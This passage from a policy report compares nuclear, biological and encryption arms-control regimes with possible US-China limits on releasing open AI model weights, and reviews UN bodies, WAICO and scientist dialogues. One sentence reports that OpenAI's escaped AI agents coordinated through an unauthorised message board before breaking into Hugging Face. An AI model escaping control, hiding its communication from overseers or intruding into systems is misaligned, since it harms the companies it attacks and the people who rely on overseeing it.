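The superpowers had more success when they restricted other countries. They began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and would get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Those that already had them promised not to share weapons technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that the duty to negotiate had no timeline. *The Nuclear Club* describes how the treaty set a cutoff of 1 January 1967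 for recognition as a nuclear power, which limited the group to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance largely by comparing the nuclear material a government declares with what inspectors find. Inspectors use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. The agency counts plutonium in units of 8 kilograms, roughly the amount it assumes a country would need for a first bomb. If there is a discrepancy, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers each have a veto.

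Those five do not have to accept the same inspections. They have opened some civilian sites voluntarily, but the agency has no authority over their arsenals. Washington and Moscow created an international inspectorate without submitting their own weapons to it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has held up reasonably well. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty has stayed in force even when its members' regular review conferences have failed. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences each failed over another regional issue.

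The part of the nonproliferation regime most relevant to open-weight models is the nuclear powers' promise not to transfer their weapons to others. Publishing a model's weights transfers the model to anyone who wants it. The United States and China could likewise keep their strongest models and promise not to give them away. But they would be giving up a way to win markets, which the nuclear powers hardly had to do.

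### Why two enemies worked together

Before 2015, scholars mostly explained the NPT either as a grand bargain that nearly every country preferred to a world full of nuclear states, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on the rest. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the treaty needed both willing compliance and coercion. A few countries would have built bombs unless they were coerced, and the superpowers could bear the burden of coercing them only because most others complied willingly.

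The superpowers also had to act together. If Washington had punished a country for seeking a bomb while Moscow courted it, the United States would have borne the whole burden of enforcement and lost a friend as well. Coe and Vaynman argue that both powers came to fear proliferation among their own allies after France and China got the bomb and became harder to manage. Coe and Vaynman test the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted to countries that failed to join or obey the treaty, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

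In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that this account overstates the role of unruly allies. He argues that Moscow's main worry was always Germany, and that the Americans changed course because the Soviet Union was catching up militarily. In the 1950s the United States had shared some nuclear weapons with its NATO allies to strengthen the alliance. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, loose control over those weapons endangered the United States itself, and avoiding war came to matter more than pleasing allies.

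Both accounts suggest that great powers will stop sharing a technology when sharing starts to threaten them, even if they lose some influence by doing so. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have reached that point with open models.

Two evenly matched powers may also be poor at policing others. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, find that countries could evade pressure during the Cold War because there were two superpowers, and that American dominance afterwards greatly strengthened the nonproliferation regime. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the cooperation the regime was built on.

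The collusion argument applies only partly to AI, because the strongest open models come mostly from American and Chinese companies. The two governments would have to restrain their own developers before they had reason to restrain anyone else's. They could then divide the work on third countries much as the superpowers did, with each pressing its own partners and neither rewarding a country the other had penalised.

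### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year, and in 1978 they published common guidelines. Each wanted to keep its exports from being used in bombs, but none wanted to refuse a sale that a competitor would then make.

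The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines list nuclear goods that members should export only if the buyer accepts IAEA inspections. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group added a list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Members agree on the lists by consensus, but the guidelines are not legally binding, and each government issues or refuses its own licences without review by an international inspector. Members tell one another when they refuse a licence for goods on this second list, and they are supposed to consult before selling what another has refused.

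The Nuclear Suppliers Group outlasted the Cold War, and China joined in 2004. Both of today's leading AI powers have bent its rules for a friendly country. The United States persuaded the group to exempt India in 2008, and China has built reactors in Pakistan despite complaints that the guidelines forbade it.

Of the five cases, this one would require the fewest new rules and institutions to copy, since both governments could build on their own export rules. They could agree on a list of abilities that require a licence, and each could decide on its own companies' applications. But the suppliers' rules are written for exports to a named buyer, and an open release has none, so the two governments would also have to list the models that neither should license for open release at all.

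### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States had nuclear weapons and little military need for biological ones, and it had good reason not to want poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

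The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme's scale, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

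Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said that inspections would expose secrets at biodefence laboratories and drug companies without reliably catching cheats.

A rule against publishing dangerous weights would be less vulnerable to this kind of cheating, because nobody can hide an open release the way the Soviet Union hid its programme for two decades.

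### Why arms control is rare

The American objection in 2001 reflected a much older problem. An inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal things the inspected country has good reason to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to let each side see enough of the other's conduct to be reassured, but not enough to leave either side open to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

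Some agreements avoid the problem because each side can watch the other without its help. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a country will keep such an agreement if

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k**

- **S** is the total benefit of the agreement to both sides, which is the most that a cheat could lose.
- **G** is what the cheat gains if its secret effort succeeds, compared with being caught.
- **λ** is the chance that the effort succeeds in one round, after which everyone knows about it.
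- **τ** is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- **k** is the cost of the effort.
- **δ** is the value of the next round relative to this one.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. With illustrative values of S = 1, G = 4, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, if cheating has a 20 per cent chance of success in each round, the rival must be able to detect it at least 61 per cent of the time. If the chance is only 10 per cent, a detection rate of 21 per cent is enough.

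Weapons that take a long time to build are easier to limit. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory could quickly switch from civilian to military planes and only inspectors could have kept track of what it was making. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how poorly prepared it was.

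Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his personal security office. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

Better-designed inspections can help rivals reach agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on medium-range missiles while the Americans asked for access to almost any missile site. They reached a deal in 1987 after narrowing that access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones.

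Published weights, like battleships, can be noticed by a rival without inspectors. But a battleship took years to finish, while a release takes effect as soon as the file is online. For a release, λ in the formula is therefore 1 and τ drops out, so better surveillance no longer helps to deter cheating. With the same numbers, a cheater would lose 0.9 and gain 3.5, so the agreement would fail. It would hold only if both sides valued the agreement highly or had little to gain from publishing, as might be true of a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

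Inspectors would have to look inside the laboratories to give warning before a release, and while there they might also learn how a company had trained its model.

### Published encryption software

Encryption programs scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. US intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, while software companies wanted to sell secure products abroad. Like model weights, encryption programs were files that anyone could copy.

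In June 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

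International coordination did little to help control encryption. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group founded in 1996 whose members include the United States and Russia, put encryption on its common control list but exempted software in the public domain. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. That year an American appeals court ruled that source code was protected speech, though it later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. In January 2000 the US government began letting people post encryption source code online as long as they notified it.

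China's draft would treat open-source releases of large models in much the same way.

The episode is strong evidence that a government cannot control software after publication, but weaker evidence about what it can do beforehand. One skilled programmer could write PGP at home, and many people abroad could write an equivalent. Few companies have the money and chips to replace a frontier model that a government had held back, though more could do so if the cost of matching it fell.

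### Weights, uranium and chips

A country that wants a nuclear bomb must first obtain or make material that is scarce, heavy and radioactive. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter, so they fit on a portable disk, and copying them leaves the original intact. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws the same contrast between fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, and AI models, which spread cheaply once someone has released the weights. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can ask where each kilogram of plutonium has gone, but nobody could track every copy of a published model.

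The nuclear comparison works better for chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that advanced chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, countable and made by a concentrated industry. But chips are not radioactive, so smuggled ones are harder to find at a border. Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, because both feed a scarce input into a large facility that outsiders can detect and monitor.

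But counting chips only helps to show who could have trained a large model. A company that has trained one can publish it without using more chips. Two governments could use chip inspections to learn which companies to watch, but they would still have to decide whether to allow a release.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known recent case for borrowing from nuclear policy. They want the great powers to keep AI chips and weaponizable models away from terrorists and rogue states, as those powers have long done with fissile material. They oppose the continued open release of the weights of advanced American models, arguing that attackers have the advantage in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure. They have little faith in a voluntary pause in AI development, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it.

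This division fits most of the history. Rivals find it easier to deny a weapon to others than to give it up themselves, and a limit on publication requires only the first. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may overestimate how long denial would last. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in April 2025 that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. She would use the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences against it. The two positions are partly compatible, since a limit on publication could provide some of that time.

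Other critics, as Hatz summarises them, doubt the comparison itself because AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands, and because people disagree about how dangerous it is. She replies that a precedent can be useful without being a close match, for instance by showing what will not work. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why general usefulness matters so much. States want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. This is hardest when inspectors can't tell the two apart and the technology is used throughout the economy, so programming models look harder to restrict than uranium.

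Private ownership seems a smaller difference. Companies also sell reactors and industrial equipment, and governments control those exports by licensing the companies. The United States would find it harder to license the release of model weights, mainly because publishing them may count as speech.

### What kind of authority have rivals accepted?

The table places each regime on the scale that runs from advance notice of releases (step 1) to a binding international veto (step 5).

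| Regime | Closest step | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Binding veto (5) | Nobody, because it never took effect |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | International inspection (part of 4) | States without nuclear weapons; the five nuclear powers accepted mainly promises |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Common rules applied nationally (3), with notice of some refusals | Exporters, including both superpowers |
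| Biological Weapons Convention | Common rule applied nationally (3) | All members, without inspections |
| Encryption controls | National licensing, with a common list (a weak 3) | Mainly American exporters |

Both superpowers accepted common rules that each applied to itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, went further by opening chemical plants in the United States, Russia and China to international inspectors. It is the best precedent for inspecting rivals on equal terms, but it covers weapons that the great powers could do without. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A limit on publication might avoid this problem, because each state could keep the model for its own use.

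None of the regimes that took effect gave an international body the power to approve or refuse a great power's exports. When a country wants to sell a reactor abroad, its own government decides whether to allow the sale, and the IAEA later inspects what the buyer does with it. An AI agency that worked the same way could examine how the United States and China test and license models and report what it found, but each government would still decide whether its own companies could publish their weights.

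## What have the two governments said and agreed about international authority over AI?

Since 2025 the United States has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. China says it wants global rules made through the United Nations, but it also insists on national sovereignty, and the AI organisation it launched in 2026 has no evident power to stop a model's release. Direct talks between the two governments have produced only a channel for AI incidents and some general statements about human control.

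### Washington's refusal

*America's AI Action Plan*, which encourages open models, also has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The text, reproduced by AGORA, says that too many AI efforts by the UN, the G7, the OECD and others have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have used some of these efforts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It calls for the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in these bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. It does not propose that the US leave them.

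The plan is more supportive of common rules when Washington writes them. It calls for allies to adopt American export controls on AI technology and mentions secondary tariffs as a way to press them to do so. It also supports "plurilateral" controls, which a limited group of countries adopts together, so that the United States does not rely solely on treaty bodies.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took a harder line at the UN Security Council in September 2025, rejecting all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The United Nations' official summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, gives the phrase as "centralized control in global governance", which might mean that he objected only to centralisation. He was clearer in New Delhi the following February, when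 he said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

Kratsios told the Council that broad overregulation stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also called existential risk an ideological fixation. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* concludes that the administration doubted AI was dangerous enough to need global rules and wanted to make American AI the world's benchmark.

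The Trump administration still refuses international authority over AI although much of its doubt about the danger has faded, so that doubt cannot fully explain the refusal. In June 2026 the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking ability. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A week later he signed the White House Accord on voluntary monitoring and audits. The administration now seems to accept that the strongest models need some checks, provided that Americans decide what those checks are.

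Kratsios made the same distinction when he returned to the Security Council the day after Trump's speech. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes him as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* adds that he wanted each country to develop its own rules.

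The United States has offered friendly countries an alternative. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, Jacob Helberg of the State Department urged governments to pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to new technology (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

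Some of the American companies whose models an arbiter would judge are less hostile to the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He said governments would have to cooperate internationally, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He did not propose that an outside body approve OpenAI's releases.

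### China's support for the UN

The 2025 action plan that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published calls the UN the "main channel" for digital governance and supports the UN's new AI bodies. It also lists respect for national sovereignty among its basic principles. One of its more practical suggestions is to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could presumably accept another's test results. The plan presents these platforms as a way to help developing countries, but they could also be useful between rivals.

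Chinese diplomats have taken this position to the Security Council. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged countries to reach a consensus on global AI governance. A year later China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more international solidarity and for equal attention to development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. This sets China apart from the United States, but supporting oversight in general does not commit a government to obeying a ruling on one of its own companies.

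China risks little by asking for governance through the UN. The General Assembly can recommend rules to states but can't impose them. The Security Council can impose obligations, but China and the United States each have a veto there. In 1946 the Soviet Union wanted atomic inspectors to work under the Security Council, where it had a veto, for much the same reason. An arbiter under the Council could stop a Chinese release only if China had already given up its veto over such decisions, and none of these statements suggests that it would.

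Russia, a partner in China's new AI organisation, was more explicit. Its delegate told the Council in September 2026 that states should decide on controls at the national level, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus.

### What WAICO can do

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, in a speech that also promoted open-source development, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance.

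WAICO's 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes them all as countries of the Global South, though the term does not usually cover Russia, Belarus or Serbia, which all signed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards. Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania were among the countries that signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

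Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to:

- match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it;
- help members build up their AI capacity;
- coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem;
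- promote global AI governance in step with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

None of these is a power to license, inspect or forbid a release. The closest is coordinating governance rules, through which members might agree on a common threshold for publishing weights and each apply it at home. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty. But these would presumably bind only its members, which do not include the United States.

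Other members of WAICO can outvote China. The council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. A meeting needs two-thirds of the members to attend. If all 29 founders ratified the agreement and only the minimum of 20 came, 14 votes would be enough. (Magliveras says 13, but that is just short of two-thirds of 20.) Beijing has therefore accepted majority decisions in an international AI body, though one that has no authority over Chinese companies' models.

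The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras warns that an organisation with so few members would defeat its own purpose. Any member can leave with a year's notice.

WAICO would also be poorly suited to limiting open models, because part of its purpose is to spread them. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend to developing countries, but they say WAICO's main resource is access to models rather than money. Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would gain little support without the popularity of its models, and that limits on foreign downloads would make the models less appealing. If the Chinese government let WAICO restrict weights, it would weaken one of the reasons for other countries to join.

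### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies without a vote in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a July draft of the resolution, limits both to non-military AI.

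The United States turned against the panel before it began work. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against, the Associated Press reported. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two of the panel's members are American and two are Chinese.

The United States had cooperated more with the UN on AI under President Biden. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed and China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries with AI, which the United States supported. Both resolutions were non-binding and passed without a vote. This record suggests that a different administration might cooperate more with the UN, but it doesn't show that any American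 government would let the UN block a release.

The panel presented its first report in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues explain that its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel described in September how OpenAI's escaped AI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they broke into Hugging Face. The panel could examine a dangerous open model in the same way, but it could not stop a company from publishing one.

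The Global Dialogue's first full session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was open to all 193 UN members. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation, and it did little to raise the meeting's standing. The session followed consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority was help with building AI capacity, while most other groups were more concerned with safety.

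The Dialogue also has limited authority. Its May 2027 session in New York will be its last under its present mandate. Magliveras writes that neither UN body can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Trump made his remark about a "globalist scheme" the same day.

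### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint text. The White House said the two sides had discussed how each approached AI safety and that American officials had raised China's misuse of AI. China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

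The two governments made their most specific commitment on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own written account of the meeting, in closely matching words. It is a political statement without inspections or penalties, and it may have been easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to make that decision. It does show that the two can agree on a narrow rule about AI when neither has to give up much.

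After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal. The channel comes closest to advance notice of releases, step 1 on the scale of ceded authority, but it is for problems that have already occurred. If criminals were using a newly published Chinese model to attack hospitals, Washington could call Beijing, but neither government could recall the weights. The two governments could also agree to use the channel for warnings before a release.

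Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, so it is unclear whether these would cover open models. China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

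Even if Bessent described the conversation accurately, only one side has described the understanding, and only aloud, so it commits the other side to little. The statement on nuclear weapons is firmer because both governments put it in writing. A release rule would need much more precise wording than either, since it would have to state which models it covered and who had tested them.

### The distillation dispute

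The sharpest American complaint about Chinese open models concerns how companies make them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot in July turned such complaints into a dispute between governments. The US government responded by threatening sanctions and export restrictions, which it can impose without anyone else's consent.

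An arbiter that judged only how dangerous a model was would not settle this dispute over distillation. A company could distil a harmless model from a rival's, or train a dangerous one without copying anybody. If the United States insisted that the arbiter also block models made by illicit distillation, the arbiter would have to inspect training records, and China might see that demand as a way to protect American companies. A safety body also could not settle China's grievance over American limits on chips.

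Distillation also complicates joint testing, because a rival's testers could keep a model's answers and use them to train other models. American companies that believe Chinese laboratories have already collected answers through false accounts would be reluctant to give Chinese evaluators wide access. This is another reason for each government to test its own country's models and share only the results.

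### What blocks an arbiter

Washington rejects international oversight of all AI, including closed models, which suggests that open models aren't its main reason for refusing an arbiter. Kratsios stated this position ten months before the July dispute over Kimi K3, and the arguments he gave at the UN, about bureaucracy, innovation and central control, apply equally to closed models. The White House has also avoided claiming such authority for itself. Tanner and colleagues note that Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Since the administration won't formally require American companies to get its own permission, it is unlikely to make them get permission from an international body.

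The American record is therefore much better evidence of a general refusal to be bound than of an objection specific to open weights. Open models may still reinforce that refusal, because the Action Plan leaves release decisions to developers and expresses the hope that American models will become global standards. But the United States could drop both policies and still reject an international arbiter.

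China's position is harder to judge because the United States has rejected binding international control so firmly that Beijing has not had to respond to a serious offer of it. China can publicly support global governance without finding out what that would require of Moonshot or Alibaba. The best evidence is its draft domestic licensing rules, which accept that open release can be limited but put a Chinese ministry in charge. Those rules and the action plan's language on sovereignty both suggest that China objects to outside authority.

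Openness probably matters more to China than to the United States. China has promised developing countries access to AI, and WAICO's functions include support for open source. An international arbiter that could forbid only a few very dangerous releases would mainly face objections over sovereignty. An arbiter that could forbid any frontier release would also threaten China's influence abroad.

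## What can talks between American and Chinese scientists contribute?

Scientists from the two countries can work out how to test a model for dangerous abilities before either government is ready to negotiate a limit on releases. Since 2023 leading researchers have signed five joint statements on AI risk, and the latest asks governments to delay some open-weight releases. But none of them specifies how dangerous a model must be for its release to be prohibited, and there is little evidence that the talks have changed policy in either country.

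### How a Track 2 dialogue is supposed to work

Diplomats call official negotiations Track 1. In a Track 2 dialogue, scientists, retired officials and other experts from rival countries meet as individuals, usually off the record. They can discuss concessions that a serving diplomat could not mention without seeming to offer them.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways such talks might help. Participants may find a policy that both governments could accept, then take it to officials they know at home. They may also learn enough about each other's intentions to make each side more confident that the other would keep an agreement. Either way, the participants need access to people in power who have a reason to act.

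### Pugwash, the test ban and missile defence

The best-known example of talks between scientists from rival countries is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries met in a Canadian fishing village to discuss nuclear weapons. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) calls the first conference a rare channel between scientists from East and West.

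One early subject was a ban on nuclear tests. Such a ban was hard to verify because underground explosions can resemble small earthquakes, and the Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed "black boxes" that would record tremors without on-site visits. British Pugwash (2025) credits this meeting and the talks that followed with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

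But that treaty banned every kind of test except underground ones, so it did not need the boxes, which were the scientists' main technical idea. The scientists may still have helped to show that both sides wanted a deal. Governments were also under public pressure. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, 11,000 scientists signed a 1957 appeal against testing within a few months of its launch. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist von Hippel (2025) argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged.

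Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had concluded that such defences would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. Each could overwhelm the other's defences by building more warheads. In a crisis, each would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation.

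The Soviet scientists needed persuading, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which draws mainly on research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The head of their delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Soviet participants had connections to the country's leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and to its arms control commission. The leadership took notice when a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits at a 1967 conference and a Soviet military official argued against them there. The treaty allowed each country to defend only two sites, later reduced to one.

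The evidence is weakest on whether the scientists changed Soviet leaders' minds. Few records show what the scientists told them. The leaders also heard the argument from American officials, wanted an arms agreement of some kind, and may have decided that missile defences would not work. According to the case study, it is about equally likely that they would have accepted limits regardless and that the scientists' concerns were crucial.

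Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, but note that many of the relevant records are still classified. A review by the Urban Institute, summarised in *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in both treaties. Even if Pugwash did play that role, the missile treaty came 15 years after the first conference, while AI developers release a new generation of models every few months.

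### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants asked governments to require registration of powerful models, including open-source copies, as well as outside audits and procedures for shutting down unsafe systems (IDAIS 2023). The shutdown procedures would be hard to apply to a model whose weights have been published.

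At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
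- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The Beijing statement's signatories wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution" of dangerous models, which would presumably cover open release, though the statement does not mention weights. They also proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on an international audit of its AI rules. That proposal is close to the inspected national licensing described earlier as step 4.

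Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. Another was Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, which published GLM-5.3 in 2026. That model can complete some multi-stage cyberattacks in simulations. The signatories did not attach a test to the fourth line, so nobody can tell from the statement whether this capability crosses it.

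IDAIS met in Venice that September, and its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. An international body would bring national AI safety authorities together to agree on registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. Before deployment, developers of models above set thresholds would have to make a "safety case", a detailed argument that the system is safe. Governments and philanthropists would pay for research on ways to check other countries' safety claims.

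The Venice statement does not mention weights either. If publishing weights counts as deployment, developers would have to make the safety case before release, and the signatories suggest that states could require independent experts to approve that case. They also want developers to keep monitoring their systems after deployment, which the developer of an open model mostly cannot do. Futurism complained that the statement was relatively vague about what the risks were.

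The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive their developers. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the meeting's three requests: mandatory safety testing and monitoring, "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards, and research on systems designed to be safe from the start. None of these requests is specific to open models.

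The fifth statement, from London in April 2026, is the first to address when developers should publish weights. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in Chinese and English. The signatories want governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability that trigger testing and delayed release. They want this done through a "legal compact" rather than voluntary promises alone. They write that delays are "particularly important for frontier open-weight releases, which are irreversible".

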